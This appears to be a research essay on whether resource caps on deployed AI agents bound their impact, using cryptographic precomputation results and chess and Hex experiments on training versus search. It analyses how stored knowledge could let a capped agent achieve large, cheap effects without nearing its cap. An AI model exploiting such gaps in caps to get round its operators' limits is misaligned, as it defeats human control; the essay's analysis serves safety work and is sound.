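# Whether a resource cap on a deployed AI agent can bound its impact when its knowledge was acquired in training

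## The argument that knowledge from training escapes a cap on a deployed agent

A resource cap on an AI agent limits what the agent may use while it runs, such as computation, money, time and calls to outside tools. Engineers set such caps mostly to control costs, but some writers on AI safety hope that a small enough cap would also keep an agent's effects on the world small, whatever the agent is trying to achieve. The objection is that the model inside the agent has already absorbed much of what people have written down, including ways to produce large effects with few resources. Discovering those methods took a lot of resources, but a cap that starts at deployment doesn't count that earlier use.

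### Agents, pretraining and caps

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building one, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a vast body of books, code, scientific papers and web pages. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. A network predicts a chemistry textbook better if its weights encode some chemistry, so the weights accumulate facts and methods. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and answering a question takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took.

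A model by itself is not an agent. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes an agent as having four parts: a goal, a memory, an interface through which it observes and acts, and a generator that works out courses of action as it goes. In practice, a program around the model, called the scaffolding, puts the goal and the latest observations into the model's input, carries out the action named in the output, and repeats. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that even a model without further tuning can be used this way, because its output approximates what a person with that goal would write. Such a person may know a great deal, and the output can draw on the same knowledge.

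A deployment cap limits what this loop may consume. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, set a separate limit for each resource; their examples allow 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), 50 calls to outside services, ten rounds and five dollars. Reaching any one limit ends the run. If the agent hands work to sub-agents, their budgets must fit inside its own, so it can't get more resources by delegating. Ye and Tan motivate the limits with a case from late 2025, in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. All eight agent frameworks they compared offer limits on rounds and running time.

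Their scheme also lists the agent's skills, which include knowledge domains such as law and medicine as well as tools such as web search. An operator can forbid a skill, but none of the resources in their example budget measures how much the model already knows.

### Why a cap might bound impact whatever the goal

Impact here means the size of the change an agent causes in the world, whatever its goal. It is hard to define well, and *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) treats the definition as its first challenge. The paper tries to make the agent itself reluctant to cause large changes. The Alignment Forum's entry *Low impact* illustrates the idea with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep filling a cauldron that is already full. A low-impact agent would fill the cauldron while changing as little else as possible. A cap limits the agent from outside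 without changing its goal, which appeals to anyone who doubts that developers can get the goal right.

A resource cap might bound a deployed agent's impact because the agent depends on resources. Any agent with goals needs them, according to *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, and an agent without computing power stops altogether. In EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Eric Drexler described existing AI systems as performing services "in bounded time with bounded resources". Yudkowsky (2017), in *Limited AGI*, suggests that an AI with a task of limited scope may need only limited material and cognitive powers, so the safety principle becomes "don't run the search" instead of making sure that the search returns the right answer. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) considers using malicious hackers' total computing resources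 to derive an upper bound on what they could do, and doing the same for AI systems. But it concedes that nobody had a satisfactory axiomatic theory of rational thinking under computational limits, which is roughly what such a bound would require.

This hope depends mostly on search, which is any work of finding a good action among many candidates, by thinking, computing or trying. Most ways of spending five dollars have about five dollars' worth of effect, but a few have far more. Those few have high leverage, which is the ratio of an action's impact to the resources it consumes.

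Let R be the cap on the agent's resources, s the part it spends on search and e the part it spends on carrying out what it finds, so that s + e ≤ R. If the best action it finds has leverage L, its impact is at most L × e, and therefore at most L × R. The cap bounds impact only if something else bounds L. The hope is that the need to search does this, because high-leverage actions are rare and the leverage an agent reaches grows with s, which comes out of R. A small cap would then leave the agent little chance of finding a high-leverage action and few resources to carry one out.

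### The objection in four premises

The weak point is the assumption that L depends on live search alone, the search that an agent performs while deployed. It also depends on what the agent knew at the start. The objection runs as follows:

1. Some cheap actions have very large effects.
2. Finding such an action costs far more than carrying it out.
3. People and training runs did much of the finding before deployment, and the model's weights hold the results.
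4. Recalling a result costs the deployed agent almost nothing.

Oral rehydration is a benign example that fits all four. Sugar and salt in clean water, in the right proportions, keep a child with cholera alive, and the treatment has saved tens of millions of lives. Physiologists and doctors spent years on laboratory work and clinical trials to establish it. The recipe fits in a sentence and appears in many documents, and a language model can produce it for a fraction of a cent.

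Economists and computer scientists use the term amortisation for the underlying pattern, in which someone pays a cost once and many later uses become cheap. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes it in a discussion of models that anyone can download. If a model's abilities come entirely from pretraining, "the model trainer has paid those costs for you". The remark is about prices, and the same passage also considers models that need large amounts of computation every time someone uses them. Each user of such a model pays again, as does a thief who has stolen the weights. A deployment cap limits a model of this kind much more. How far the third premise holds therefore depends partly on how developers divide computation between training and use.

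Two conclusions might follow. The strong one is that the cap bounds nothing. This is true only if earlier search (search completed before deployment, in human history or during training) has already found how to carry out at least one disastrous action, so that the agent only has to recall the method and execute it with few resources. The moderate conclusion is that the cap bounds only the live search that remains, which requires only that stored knowledge shorten the search. A cap may then still be worth having, but judging how much protection it gives requires knowing what knowledge the model acquired in training as well as the size of the budget.

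Foster notes that conventional limits act only when a program exceeds them, and by then an agent may have done something irreversible. A cap stops a runaway agent because it uses a lot of resources, but an agent that recalls an action that needs few resources and has a large effect may never come near the cap.

Parts of this argument appear in published work, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, come closest to the whole. They want to hold an AI to human level by limiting its operations per second and its working memory, but they warn that a machine with limited hardware could still far exceed people in the quality of its thought. They also consider it unsafe to allow more than 10 Gb of storage, because an AI with an offline copy of Wikipedia would have "direct access to all human knowledge". They respond to this worry about stored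 knowledge by limiting storage as well. (A language model of ten billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes.) They do not discuss leverage, or whose resources went into the search that produced an encyclopedia's knowledge. The inequality above, the four premises as a set and the split between a strong and a moderate conclusion are reconstructions, and do not appear in any of the works named so far.

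### A lock with 10,000 combinations

A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, and a cap allows 100 tries. Someone who knows nothing about the combination has a 1% chance of opening the lock. With a note that narrows the candidates to 50, the same person is certain to open it within the cap, after about 25 tries on average.

The note has cut the number of candidates by a factor of 200, which is about 7.6 bits of information, since each bit halves the number of candidates and 2 to the power 7.6 is roughly 200. In general, with N combinations, B tries and k bits of reliable information, the chance of success is B × 2ᵏ / N, up to a maximum of 1. One more bit therefore has the same effect as doubling the cap. The lock's owner cannot undo this by tightening the cap, because even a single try now succeeds 2% of the time, twice the newcomer's original chance with a hundred tries.

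Producing the note took work. If its author ruled out the other 9,950 combinations by trying each one, none of those tries counts against the newcomer's limit of a hundred tries. If a thousand newcomers read the note, the author's work averages about ten tries per newcomer.

The cap matters again when the lock has more combinations. A six-digit lock has a million, and the note's 7.6 bits narrow them to about 5,000. A hundred tries then succeed 2% of the time, compared with 0.01% without the note. This illustrates the moderate conclusion, since the note makes success 200 times more likely but the cap still stops the newcomer in 49 cases out of 50.

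A general search procedure that Leonid Levin devised in the 1970s takes less time when it starts with better prior knowledge. It runs many candidate programs and gives each a share of the time in proportion to its prior probability. It finds a solution in roughly the solution's own running time divided by that probability, so doubling the probability roughly halves the search time. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) restates Levin's guarantees for language models and develops algorithms that use computation when the model is used to solve problems absent from training. If this is right, training shortens the search a deployed agent must do but does not eliminate it, at least for new problems. Cryptographers have proved more precise theorems about how much a string prepared in advance can help an attacker with limited resources.

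### Which cap counts which part of the search

The total cost of the search behind an agent's action has three parts.

| Part of the search | Where the work happens | Which cap counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Human history | People experiment, fail, and write down what worked | None; a data cap restricts how much of the result reaches the model |
| Training | Computation fits the model to text and later strengthens answers that succeed | A training cap |
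| Deployment | The agent thinks, computes and tries things | A deployment cap |

The parts do not share a unit. Computation is measured in arithmetic operations, while the human part consists of working lives, laboratories and abandoned ideas, so the total is a way to keep track of the parts and cannot be expressed as a single number. Training is the easiest of the three to measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that developers can estimate the computation before a run begins and calculate it before they deploy the model.

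The accounting scheme in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that proposes worldwide limits on AI computation, goes further back than a deployment cap. For each model output, it counts all the computation that output depends on, including the training of the model and of any larger model that supplied its training data. The count stops wherever a human has significantly changed the input, so it covers training and deployment but leaves out human history. The scheme also has a smaller gap, because it does not count discarded runs when developers train several models and people keep only one. Choosing among trained models is a kind of search.

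The essay pairs a cap of 10²⁷ operations on training with a limit of 10²⁰ operations per second on use. At full speed, a system would take about 116 days to perform as many operations as the training cap allows. A week of deployment at that speed would use about 6% as many operations as that cap, not counting the human contribution.

A data cap limits which texts or how much information a model may learn from. It restricts the knowledge the model inherits from people without changing what it took people to acquire that knowledge. Nick Bostrom and Eric Drexler have each discussed similar limits on an AI's information.

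### Replies

Several replies accept that models know a great deal and deny that such knowledge does what the objection needs.

One objection is that knowledge from training is too general. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz argues that general knowledge and general intelligence together do not guarantee mastery of any particular domain, and that fitting a knowledgeable model to a new job often takes a lot of extra work. The post's examples are models from early 2025, and Mateusz acknowledges that the gap between general knowledge and mastery may not last. General knowledge can also be more useful than it looks. Suppose a newcomer trying to open a combination lock knows only that people like to use dates as combinations. If the owner did so, there are 366 possibilities, and a hundred tries will find the right one 27% of the time.

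Stored knowledge may also be out of date. If the owner has reset the lock at random since the model's knowledge cutoff, the note is useless and the chance of opening it returns to 1%. Or the knowledge may be scattered, with one digit in each of four documents that no one has ever read together. Combining them is then the search that matters, and the agent still has to do it under the cap. Foster gives a reason to expect some live search in any case. An agent in an unfamiliar setting has to discover which observations matter, what a tool will do and whether an action is reversible, and it can't learn all of this from training because the answers depend on the particular system and day.

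The remaining reply concedes that an agent may already know a method from training, but holds that it still needs resources to carry the method out. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI system's effects depend on the actions open to it, the people using it and the safeguards around it, as well as on its abilities. The recipe for oral rehydration solution, for example, was public by the 1970s, but in the following decade the Bangladeshi organisation BRAC still had to send teachers to some 12 million households before mothers across the country could use it. A cap on money and time would have stopped that programme in its first village. The reply is weakest where the action is itself a piece of text, such as a command to a computer, because carrying it out can take almost as few resources as recalling it.

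## What cryptography has proved about work done before a limited attack

Cryptographers face a version of the same problem. They cannot choose what an attacker will try, so they ask how likely any attacker with limited resources is to succeed. For a long time, their definitions covered only the resources used after the attack began. Some cryptographers then noticed how much earlier work this left out, and they and others worked out how much an attacker can gain from it.

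### A cap on running time

AES-128, a widely used cipher, encrypts messages with one of 2¹²⁸ possible keys, far too many to try one by one. Cryptographers measure a cipher's security by setting a limit on computing resources and asking how likely the best program within that limit is to break the cipher. A cipher has 128-bit security if no program taking much less than 2¹²⁸ steps is likely to break it. This definition covers every program, however it works, just as a deployment cap is supposed to hold whatever the agent's goal.

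"Every program" includes some that nobody knows how to write. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, say 160 bits, and many security systems rely on nobody finding a collision, which is a pair of different texts with the same output. There are more texts than outputs, so collisions must exist. There must therefore also be a very short program that contains one such pair and prints it instantly, and no limit on running time excludes it. Because such a program exists, Rogaway (2007) concluded in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that the safety of a hash function comes from people's inability to find a collision.

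One of his examples was SHA-1, then a standard hash function. In 2017 researchers at Google and the CWI institute in Amsterdam published a collision for it, after about 2⁶³ hash computations. Anyone can now write a fast program that prints that collision. The program had existed all along, and the researchers' work was to find it.

Rogaway avoids this difficulty by proving theorems that contain an explicit recipe for turning any attack on a larger system, such as a digital signature scheme, into a collision in the hash function. Anyone who knows how to break the signatures in the way the theorem covers therefore also knows how to find a collision. The guarantee depends on whether anyone knows how to find a collision, not on whether a fast collision-finder exists, and it lapses if someone learns how. A cap on an AI agent is in a similar position if it depends on the agent not knowing a method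 that uses few resources.

Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, showed that the problem extends beyond hash functions, where the answer is very short. An influential 1994 definition counted only an attack's running time. It therefore allowed a program containing a table of all 2¹²⁸ AES keys, sorted by the output each produces, which breaks the cipher by looking up the key. A revised definition adds the program's length to its running time, which makes the total for the table as large as the total for the search it replaces. The storage limit that Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed for AI systems is a similar fix. Bernstein and Lange found attacks with much smaller tables that the revised definition still allows.

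A clear example is P-256, a standard elliptic curve that many websites use to set up encrypted connections. The best known attack without preparation takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attacker who already has a table of about 2⁸⁵ entries needs only about 2⁸⁶ steps. Building the table takes about 2¹⁷⁰ steps, far more than the ordinary attack, but the standard definition of security counts only the work of running an attack, not the work of finding it. P-256 therefore falls far short of its advertised security under that definition.

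Bernstein and Lange stress that users have nothing to worry about, because nobody can carry out 2¹⁷⁰ steps of preparation. That reassurance doesn't apply to a language model, because its developer has finished the preparation before deployment.

### What a string of advice can gain

Cryptographers measure the gain by splitting the attacker into two stages. In the model used in *Non-Uniform Bounds in the Random-Permutation, Ideal-Cipher, and Generic-Group Models* (Coretti, Dodis and Guo, 2018), a preparation stage with unlimited computing power sees the whole function under attack and writes down S bits of advice. An attack stage then receives the advice and a randomly chosen target, and may query the function at most T times. T corresponds to a deployment cap. S measures the size of the advice, and the model sets no limit on the work that went into producing it.

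The simplest problem in their paper is inverting a random permutation. A permutation rearranges N points so that no two land in the same place. The attacker is given a point y and must find the point x that the permutation sends to y, but can compute the permutation only in the forward direction. Without advice, each query succeeds with probability about 1/N, so T queries succeed with probability about T/N. With S bits of advice, the best probability rises to about ST/N.

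If N = 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion points) and T = 2²⁰ (about a million queries), an attacker without advice succeeds about once in a million attempts. With advice of size S = 2²⁰, the formula gives a success probability of 1, or near certainty.

Martin Hellman published the idea behind this attack in 1980, and for a permutation it is easy to follow:

1. Apply the permutation to a point, then to the result, and so on. Since no two points land in the same place, the walk must eventually return to where it started, so the points form closed loops.
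2. During preparation, walk round every loop and record a marker every 2²⁰ steps, along with the marker before it. About 2²⁰ markers cover all 2⁴⁰ points.
3. During the attack, start at y and walk forward to the next marker. Jump back to the marker before it, and walk forward again until the next step would land on y. The last point before y is x.

The two walks in the attack are together as long as one gap between markers, or about 2²⁰ queries. Preparation takes 2⁴⁰ steps, one for each point. The markers fill about ten megabytes, which is more than 2²⁰ bits because each marker takes dozens of bits to store. The formulas leave out logarithmic factors of this size.

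Coretti and colleagues also prove that no attack can do much better. S bits of advice help the attacker at most about as much as knowing the permutation's value at roughly S × T points, with the rest still random. The target is one of the known points with probability about ST/N. Otherwise the advice doesn't help, and each query is a blind guess. This bound matters for deployment caps because it holds however long the preparation lasted. If S is limited and the problem is large enough, a cap on T still stops the attacker.

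Discrete logarithms follow a different formula. In a group of N elements, it is easy to raise a fixed element g to the power x, but often hard to recover x from the result. Without advice, an attacker who treats the group as a black box, ignoring how the elements are written, succeeds with probability about T²/N. The T is squared because T computed elements form about T²/2 pairs, and a match within any pair can reveal x. Advice raises the probability to about ST²/N.

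| Problem | N | T | Without advice | With S = 2²⁰ | T that restores odds of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting a permutation | 2⁴⁰ | 2²⁰ | T/N, one in a million | ST/N, near certainty | 1 |
| Discrete logarithm | 2⁶⁰ | 2²⁰ | T²/N, one in a million | ST²/N, near certainty | about 1,000 |

The last column shows how far the defender would have to lower the cap to cancel the advice. For the permutation, the cap must fall from a million queries to one. For discrete logarithms, it must fall to about a thousand, because halving T there cuts the attacker's chances by a factor of four. How well a tighter cap compensates for stored knowledge therefore depends on the problem as well as the size of the budget.

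Under these formulas, advice helps the attacker much less than the note did with the 10,000-combination lock. Each bit of the note doubled the chance of success, but here doubling the chance takes twice as many bits, so a million bits of advice do no more than a 20-bit note would. The advice is less useful because it has to serve for whichever target comes up later, and most of it concerns points that turn out not to matter, whereas the note was about one particular lock. A language model can hold either kind of knowledge. A default password for a certain router is like the note, while a general text on networking is like the advice, since it has to be useful across many networks.

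For many of the other constructions that Coretti and colleagues analyse, including widely used methods of authenticating messages, nobody knows how much advice helps, because the best known attack is far weaker than the proven ceiling allows.

### Two ways to charge for the preparation

Bernstein and Lange considered several ways to make the definition of security count the work of preparation again, and recommended two. Both have counterparts in the debate over AI agents.

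The first is to measure an attack by the area of the chip multiplied by the time it runs, which hardware designers call the AT metric. A large table then raises the total, because the chip that stores it must be large and stays in use throughout the attack. In the permutation example, about 2²⁰ units of storage are in use for 2²⁰ steps, which gives a product of 2⁴⁰, the same as trying every point. For P-256, the advantage of preparation disappears almost entirely, because an attacker with that much chip area could have run many ordinary attacks in parallel and finished just as soon.

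If the AT metric were applied to an agent, it would count the memory that holds the model's weights for as long as the agent runs. But it cancels a table's advantage only if the same hardware could rebuild the contents about as fast as it can look them up. The hardware can do that for the cryptographic tables here, which hold the results of computations, but not for knowledge that came from clinical trials or from decades of operating power stations, because a chip cannot repeat those.

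Their other recommendation, constructivity, directly addresses how the attack is found. An attack A counts only if a small program B can print it using few computing resources. Security depends on how likely A is to succeed when A has a resource limit and B has both a resource limit and a size limit. Without the size limit, B could contain a finished copy of A. The short program that prints a collision counts as an attack under the old definition but not under this one, at least for hash functions with very long outputs, because no B is known that could print it within both limits.

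For a language model, A is the trained model and B is the training run, including its code and text. A limit on the amount of computation in B is a training cap, and some laws already use that measure. A limit on the size of B is close to a data cap, since nearly all of its length is text. Bernstein and Lange's discussion suggests why the text matters so much. They ask whether real attackers must start from something small, and answer that people are, for these purposes, rather small chips. They then raise the objection that many people working together make a large chip and have already written programs of many gigabytes. In reply, they imagine a small program that simulates a world in which intelligent life evolves and invents the attack. Such a B would be short but would have to work through something like human history, which a training run avoids by starting from what people wrote.

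Bernstein and Lange argue that leaving preparation out when measuring the work an attack takes can make users less safe, although it might seem simpler and more cautious. One of their examples is a signature scheme with two adjustable sizes, for a user who lacks the resources to increase both. If preparation isn't counted, one of the sizes looks too weak. The user enlarges it, shrinks the other to compensate, and ends up easier to break by any attack that a real attacker could carry out. An operator could make a similar mistake by assuming that an AI agent already knows every dangerous method and therefore seeing no point in limiting live search. The limit might still stop the agent from finding methods that nobody has found yet.

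Preparation still matters when the attacker spreads it over many targets. Divided among 2⁴⁰ targets, about a trillion, the preparation against P-256 still comes to 2¹³⁰ steps per target, compared with about 2⁸⁵ to run the attack. Sharing makes the preparation per use small only when the number of uses is comparable to the ratio of preparation work to the work of each use.

### Salting

A defender can also make preparation useless by changing the target after the attacker has finished preparing. If a website stores a plain hash of each password, a thief who steals the list can look the hashes up in a table computed years before. Careful websites prevent this by adding a random string, called the salt, to each password before hashing it, and storing the salt with the hash. The salt need not be secret, as long as the attacker can't predict it when building the table.

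Without a salt, a few hundred bits of advice are enough to guarantee a collision, since the advice can simply be a collision. Coretti and colleagues analyse a salted version, in which the attacker learns a random starting value only after the preparation stage has ended. For an idealised version of the design behind the SHA-2 hash functions, they prove that the probability of finding a collision is then at most about ST²/N, where S is the number of bits of advice, T the number of queries and N the number of possible outputs. With a 256-bit output, a gigabyte of advice and 2⁶⁰ queries, this bound is about one in 10³¹.

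Operators can salt some of what an AI agent might know by changing passwords, network addresses and configurations after the model's knowledge cutoff, which makes the old values useless. Salting has no effect on a stored method that works for every salt. The theorem rules out such methods by assuming an ideal cipher with no exploitable pattern, but that assumption doesn't hold for software that runs in thousands of copies with the same flaw. Operators also can't salt human biology or the properties of chemicals.

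### Logjam, a measured case

*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) reports an attack of this kind on real servers and how much computation each stage took. The attack targeted Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that others can read. The computers first agree on a large prime number. Each then sends the other a number computed from a private exponent. An eavesdropper who can solve a discrete logarithm modulo that prime can recover the key.

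Many servers still supported 512-bit primes, a leftover from American export rules of the 1990s. The researchers found that an attacker between a browser and such a server could trick both into using one of these weak primes, an attack they named Logjam. Among the million most popular domains, 82% of the vulnerable sites used the same prime, which was built into the Apache web server. The standard advice was that reusing a good prime did no harm.

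Nearly all of the computation in the number field sieve, the fastest known method for this problem, depends only on the prime. For each prime, Adrian and colleagues spent about a week of computing, most of it on solving a large system of equations, and obtained a 2.5-gigabyte table of known logarithms. After that, breaking an individual key took a median of 70 seconds on a machine with 36 processor cores. They did more preparation than the method required because a larger table makes each later attack faster.

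By the paper's figures, the preparation took 2.5 + 7.7 = 10.2 core-years, where a core-year is the work of one processor core for a year. Each key then took about 10 core-minutes. Since 10.2 core-years is about 5.4 million core-minutes, the preparation took about 536,000 times as much computation as each key. If all 36 cores were busy for the full 70 seconds, each key took 42 core-minutes, and the ratio falls to about 128,000 to 1.

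About 564,000 servers with valid certificates used the Apache prime. If an attacker had broken one key at each of them, the preparation would have averaged under 10 core-minutes per key, roughly as much computation as each break then required. The Apache prime lacked the conditions that make P-256 safe in practice, because the preparation was feasible and enough servers shared the prime to make it worthwhile.

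The Logjam attack faced a time limit similar to a deployment cap. Several of the browsers the researchers tested gave up on a connection after about a minute. An unprepared attacker with the same 36-core machine would have needed more than three months. Preparation cut the attack to about the length of the time limit, and in Firefox the attacker could also extend the limit. Firefox restarted its clock whenever it received a certain kind of warning message, so the attacker could keep the connection open indefinitely by sending more of them.

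In RSA, another encryption system, this preparation doesn't carry over from one key to another, because each public key normally has its own large number to factor. Factoring a single 512-bit RSA number took about eight days, roughly 10,000 times as long as the 70 seconds the same machine took to find a Diffie-Hellman key.

Aaronson's blog post about the attack, *NSA in P/poly*, compares the table to an advice string that is hard to compute but "unlocks exponentially many inputs". He first suggested that servers choose at random from a library of millions of primes. Greg Maxwell objected in the comments that this only makes an attacker repeat the preparation for each prime, while longer primes make every preparation much harder. Aaronson agreed that the library would be at best a stopgap. Adrian and colleagues also recommend longer primes or a different type of key exchange, and a freshly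 generated 1024-bit prime only where neither is possible. For AI agents, this suggests that an operator who can fix a weakness gains more by doing so than by varying the details of the weak system.

### From advice strings to language models

A language model's weights resemble an advice string in that someone else produced them, using a great deal of computation, before the agent's budget began. But the resemblance is imperfect, and only some of the differences support the view that a cap can bound the agent's impact.

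The theorems allow perfect advice, since the preparation stage has unlimited computing power and chooses the most useful S bits. Pretraining has a limited budget, and what helps to predict text may not be what a later attack needs. The ceilings still hold, because limited preparation can't do better than unlimited preparation. But the proof that good advice exists is less applicable to pretraining, because training may never find that advice. Experiments that trade training against search in games measure what training gains.

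Another difference is that the preparation stage is directed at a known function, whereas pretraining is not aimed at any particular system. But many of the people who wrote the training text did have a target in mind. When someone publishes an analysis of a flaw in a widely used program, a model trained on that analysis learns material already aimed at the program. Adrian and colleagues' table was similarly useful because so many servers had adopted the same prime.

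The ceilings may not hold for real problems. They apply to random permutations and to groups that the attacker treats as black boxes, in which knowing one thing reveals little about the rest. Logjam attacked a problem with more structure. Its table held 2.5 gigabytes, or about 2³⁴ bits, and 10 core-minutes allow perhaps 2⁴¹ elementary steps. For a group of about 2⁵¹¹ elements, the formula ST²/N gives a chance of success far below one in 10¹⁰⁰. Yet the attack worked routinely, and the researchers timed it on 3,500 keys. It could exceed the ceiling because the number field sieve uses the fact that the group's elements are whole numbers with prime factors, which a black-box attacker can't see. Most of what an AI agent might attempt in the world is also highly structured. An argument that a deployment cap remains effective because S is limited therefore needs evidence about the specific problem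 as well as a figure for S.

S can still be estimated roughly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on invented biographies and counted how many facts the models could reproduce. They found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter (a single weight) when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about half that when each appeared 100 times. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to generalise from, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter.

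A model with a trillion parameters would then hold between 2 and 3.6 trillion bits, or 250 to 450 gigabytes, which is at least 100 times the size of the Logjam table. This estimate is extrapolated from models at least hundreds of times smaller. In the permutation formula, S is then about 2⁴¹. A cap of 2²⁰ queries would keep the chance of success below about one in a million only for problems with at least 2⁸¹ candidates. Without advice, 2⁴⁰ candidates would be enough.

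This calculation assumes that the model devotes its entire memory to one problem, which no real model does. But it would be just as unsafe to assume that each subject gets too little space to matter. At about one bit per character, a common estimate for English, a hundred-page manual takes about 300,000 bits, so the model would have room for several million of them. A limit on a model's total size is therefore little evidence of whether it holds a particular manual.

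Storage capacity also measures only quantity. A list of random telephone numbers can take up millions of bits, while the recipe for oral rehydration solution takes up a few hundred. Neither experiment measured how much live search a stored bit saves, and random strings and invented birth dates save none outside the test. A count of memorised facts also leaves out skills such as writing code or planning an experiment, which may shorten a search more than any fact. An agent that can use the web has further advice outside its weights, and a deployment cap counts only the call that fetches it.

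## Experiments that trade training for search

The theorems from cryptography set an upper limit on what any preparation could gain, but a real training run may gain less. Researchers have measured the actual gain by training an AI system for longer and recording how much less search it then needs to perform equally well. The cleanest results come from board games, where searching means looking ahead through possible moves.

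### Computing an answer and recalling one

A chess program can find a good move in two ways. In direct optimisation, it works out the move when it is needed. Given only the rules, it can search through possible moves and replies and choose the line that ends best, and with more time it searches further ahead. In amortised optimisation, it applies a function that training has already fitted to many problems and their solutions. It runs the position through a neural network once and plays the move the network outputs.

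A deployment cap that halves a direct optimiser's computation reduces how far ahead it can search. A purely amortised optimiser needs only enough computation for a pass through its network, so any cap above that level leaves its play unchanged. However, it does well mainly on problems that resemble its training examples, whereas a direct optimiser with enough time can also solve unfamiliar positions.

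Nearly all capable systems combine learned knowledge with search, which is the main objection to drawing a line between the two. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that learns board games by playing against itself, uses a network to suggest promising moves and then searches among them. During training, the network learns from the moves the search ranks highest, so that it can suggest them without searching. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering also combines the two, as people do when they slow down over an unfamiliar task. How well a deployment cap works on such a system depends on how much of the search further training can replace.

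### Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade between training and search in Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Larger boards make the game harder. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the size of the network and the length of training. Each snapshot saved during training played 1,024 games against every other snapshot. The results gave each one an Elo rating, the scale used to rank chess players, on which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. The best networks played as well as MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

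During training, the program searched 64 positions before each move. To measure the trade-off, Jones had snapshots for the 9×9 board search between 1 and 512 positions per move and worked out which combinations of training and search reached the same rating. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the inference compute (the computation used to run the trained model) needed for a given rating by a factor of about 15. The pattern held down to a search of a single position, where the network evaluates only the current board.

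Suppose an operator imposes a cap that cuts inference compute 225-fold. If 10 times as much training offsets a 15-fold cut, the developer can restore the old playing strength with 10 × 10 = 100 times as much training, since 225 is 15 × 15. In general, offsetting a c-fold cut takes about c^0.85 times as much training, because log 10 / log 15 is about 0.85. If the rate held across the whole range that Jones tested, about 200 times as much training would let a network of fixed size play as well evaluating one position as it once did evaluating 512. Training would then have no search left to replace, and a tighter cap would stop the network from running at all. Such a cap would be of little use to the operator, because an agent that can't run its model once can't do any useful work.

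The two rates are closer than Jones expected, because play had seemed to take much less computation than training. In absolute terms it does. The longest training runs on the 9×9 board used up to 10¹⁷ operations. A network large enough for perfect play takes about 500,000 operations to judge a position, so choosing a move by searching 64 positions takes about 32 million, and the computation in the longest training runs would be enough for roughly three billion such moves. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up. Making up for a tighter cap therefore takes a lot of extra training computation, although the developer has to do that training only once.

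Jones also found that a player with twice as much training computation as its opponent wins about two games in three. The odds are the same in a simple contest where each player draws random numbers, the highest number wins, and one player gets twice as many draws. If Hex works like this, training is a form of search that collects candidate strategies and keeps the best. Jones treats the resemblance as a possible coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

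Developers need more computation to train agents for harder problems. The computation needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step in board size, so if that trend continued, moving from 9×9 to 13×13 would multiply it by about 2,400. Jones measured the trade-off between training and search only on the 9×9 board, which a network can master in under three hours on one graphics card.

### Chess without search

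Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess, a much larger game, with no lookahead. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of the engine 8,864 days, or about 24 years.

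Ruoss and colleagues then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. The network rates each legal move, and the program plays the highest-rated one. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and here it stored the results of 24 years of search in a single file.

The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It could not have done this by remembering positions, because almost every game soon reaches a position absent from the training data. Ruoss and colleagues also tested it on 10,000 chess puzzles that each required a sequence of correct moves. It solved 95.4% of them, although only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in training.

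Its rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles, each with and without its usual search.

| Player | Live search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's value network | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Distilled network, 270 million parameters | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
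| Leela's value network | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, the teacher | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela | 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |

The distilled network finished 412 Elo points behind its teacher, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9% in a match between them. Search also strengthened the programs that learned by self-play. With 400 simulations per move, AlphaZero gained 478 Elo points over its value network alone, and Leela gained 440. Training had replaced enough search to beat nearly every human player, but if a cap had removed the remaining search, these programs would still have lost most of their games against uncapped versions of themselves.

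Increasing the network from 136 million to 270 million parameters added only 40 points, and Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether further growth would close the gap. The results against people and against programs differed, perhaps partly because people often resign lost games while programs play on. A chess master who looked at the games also found that the network made occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely than people do.

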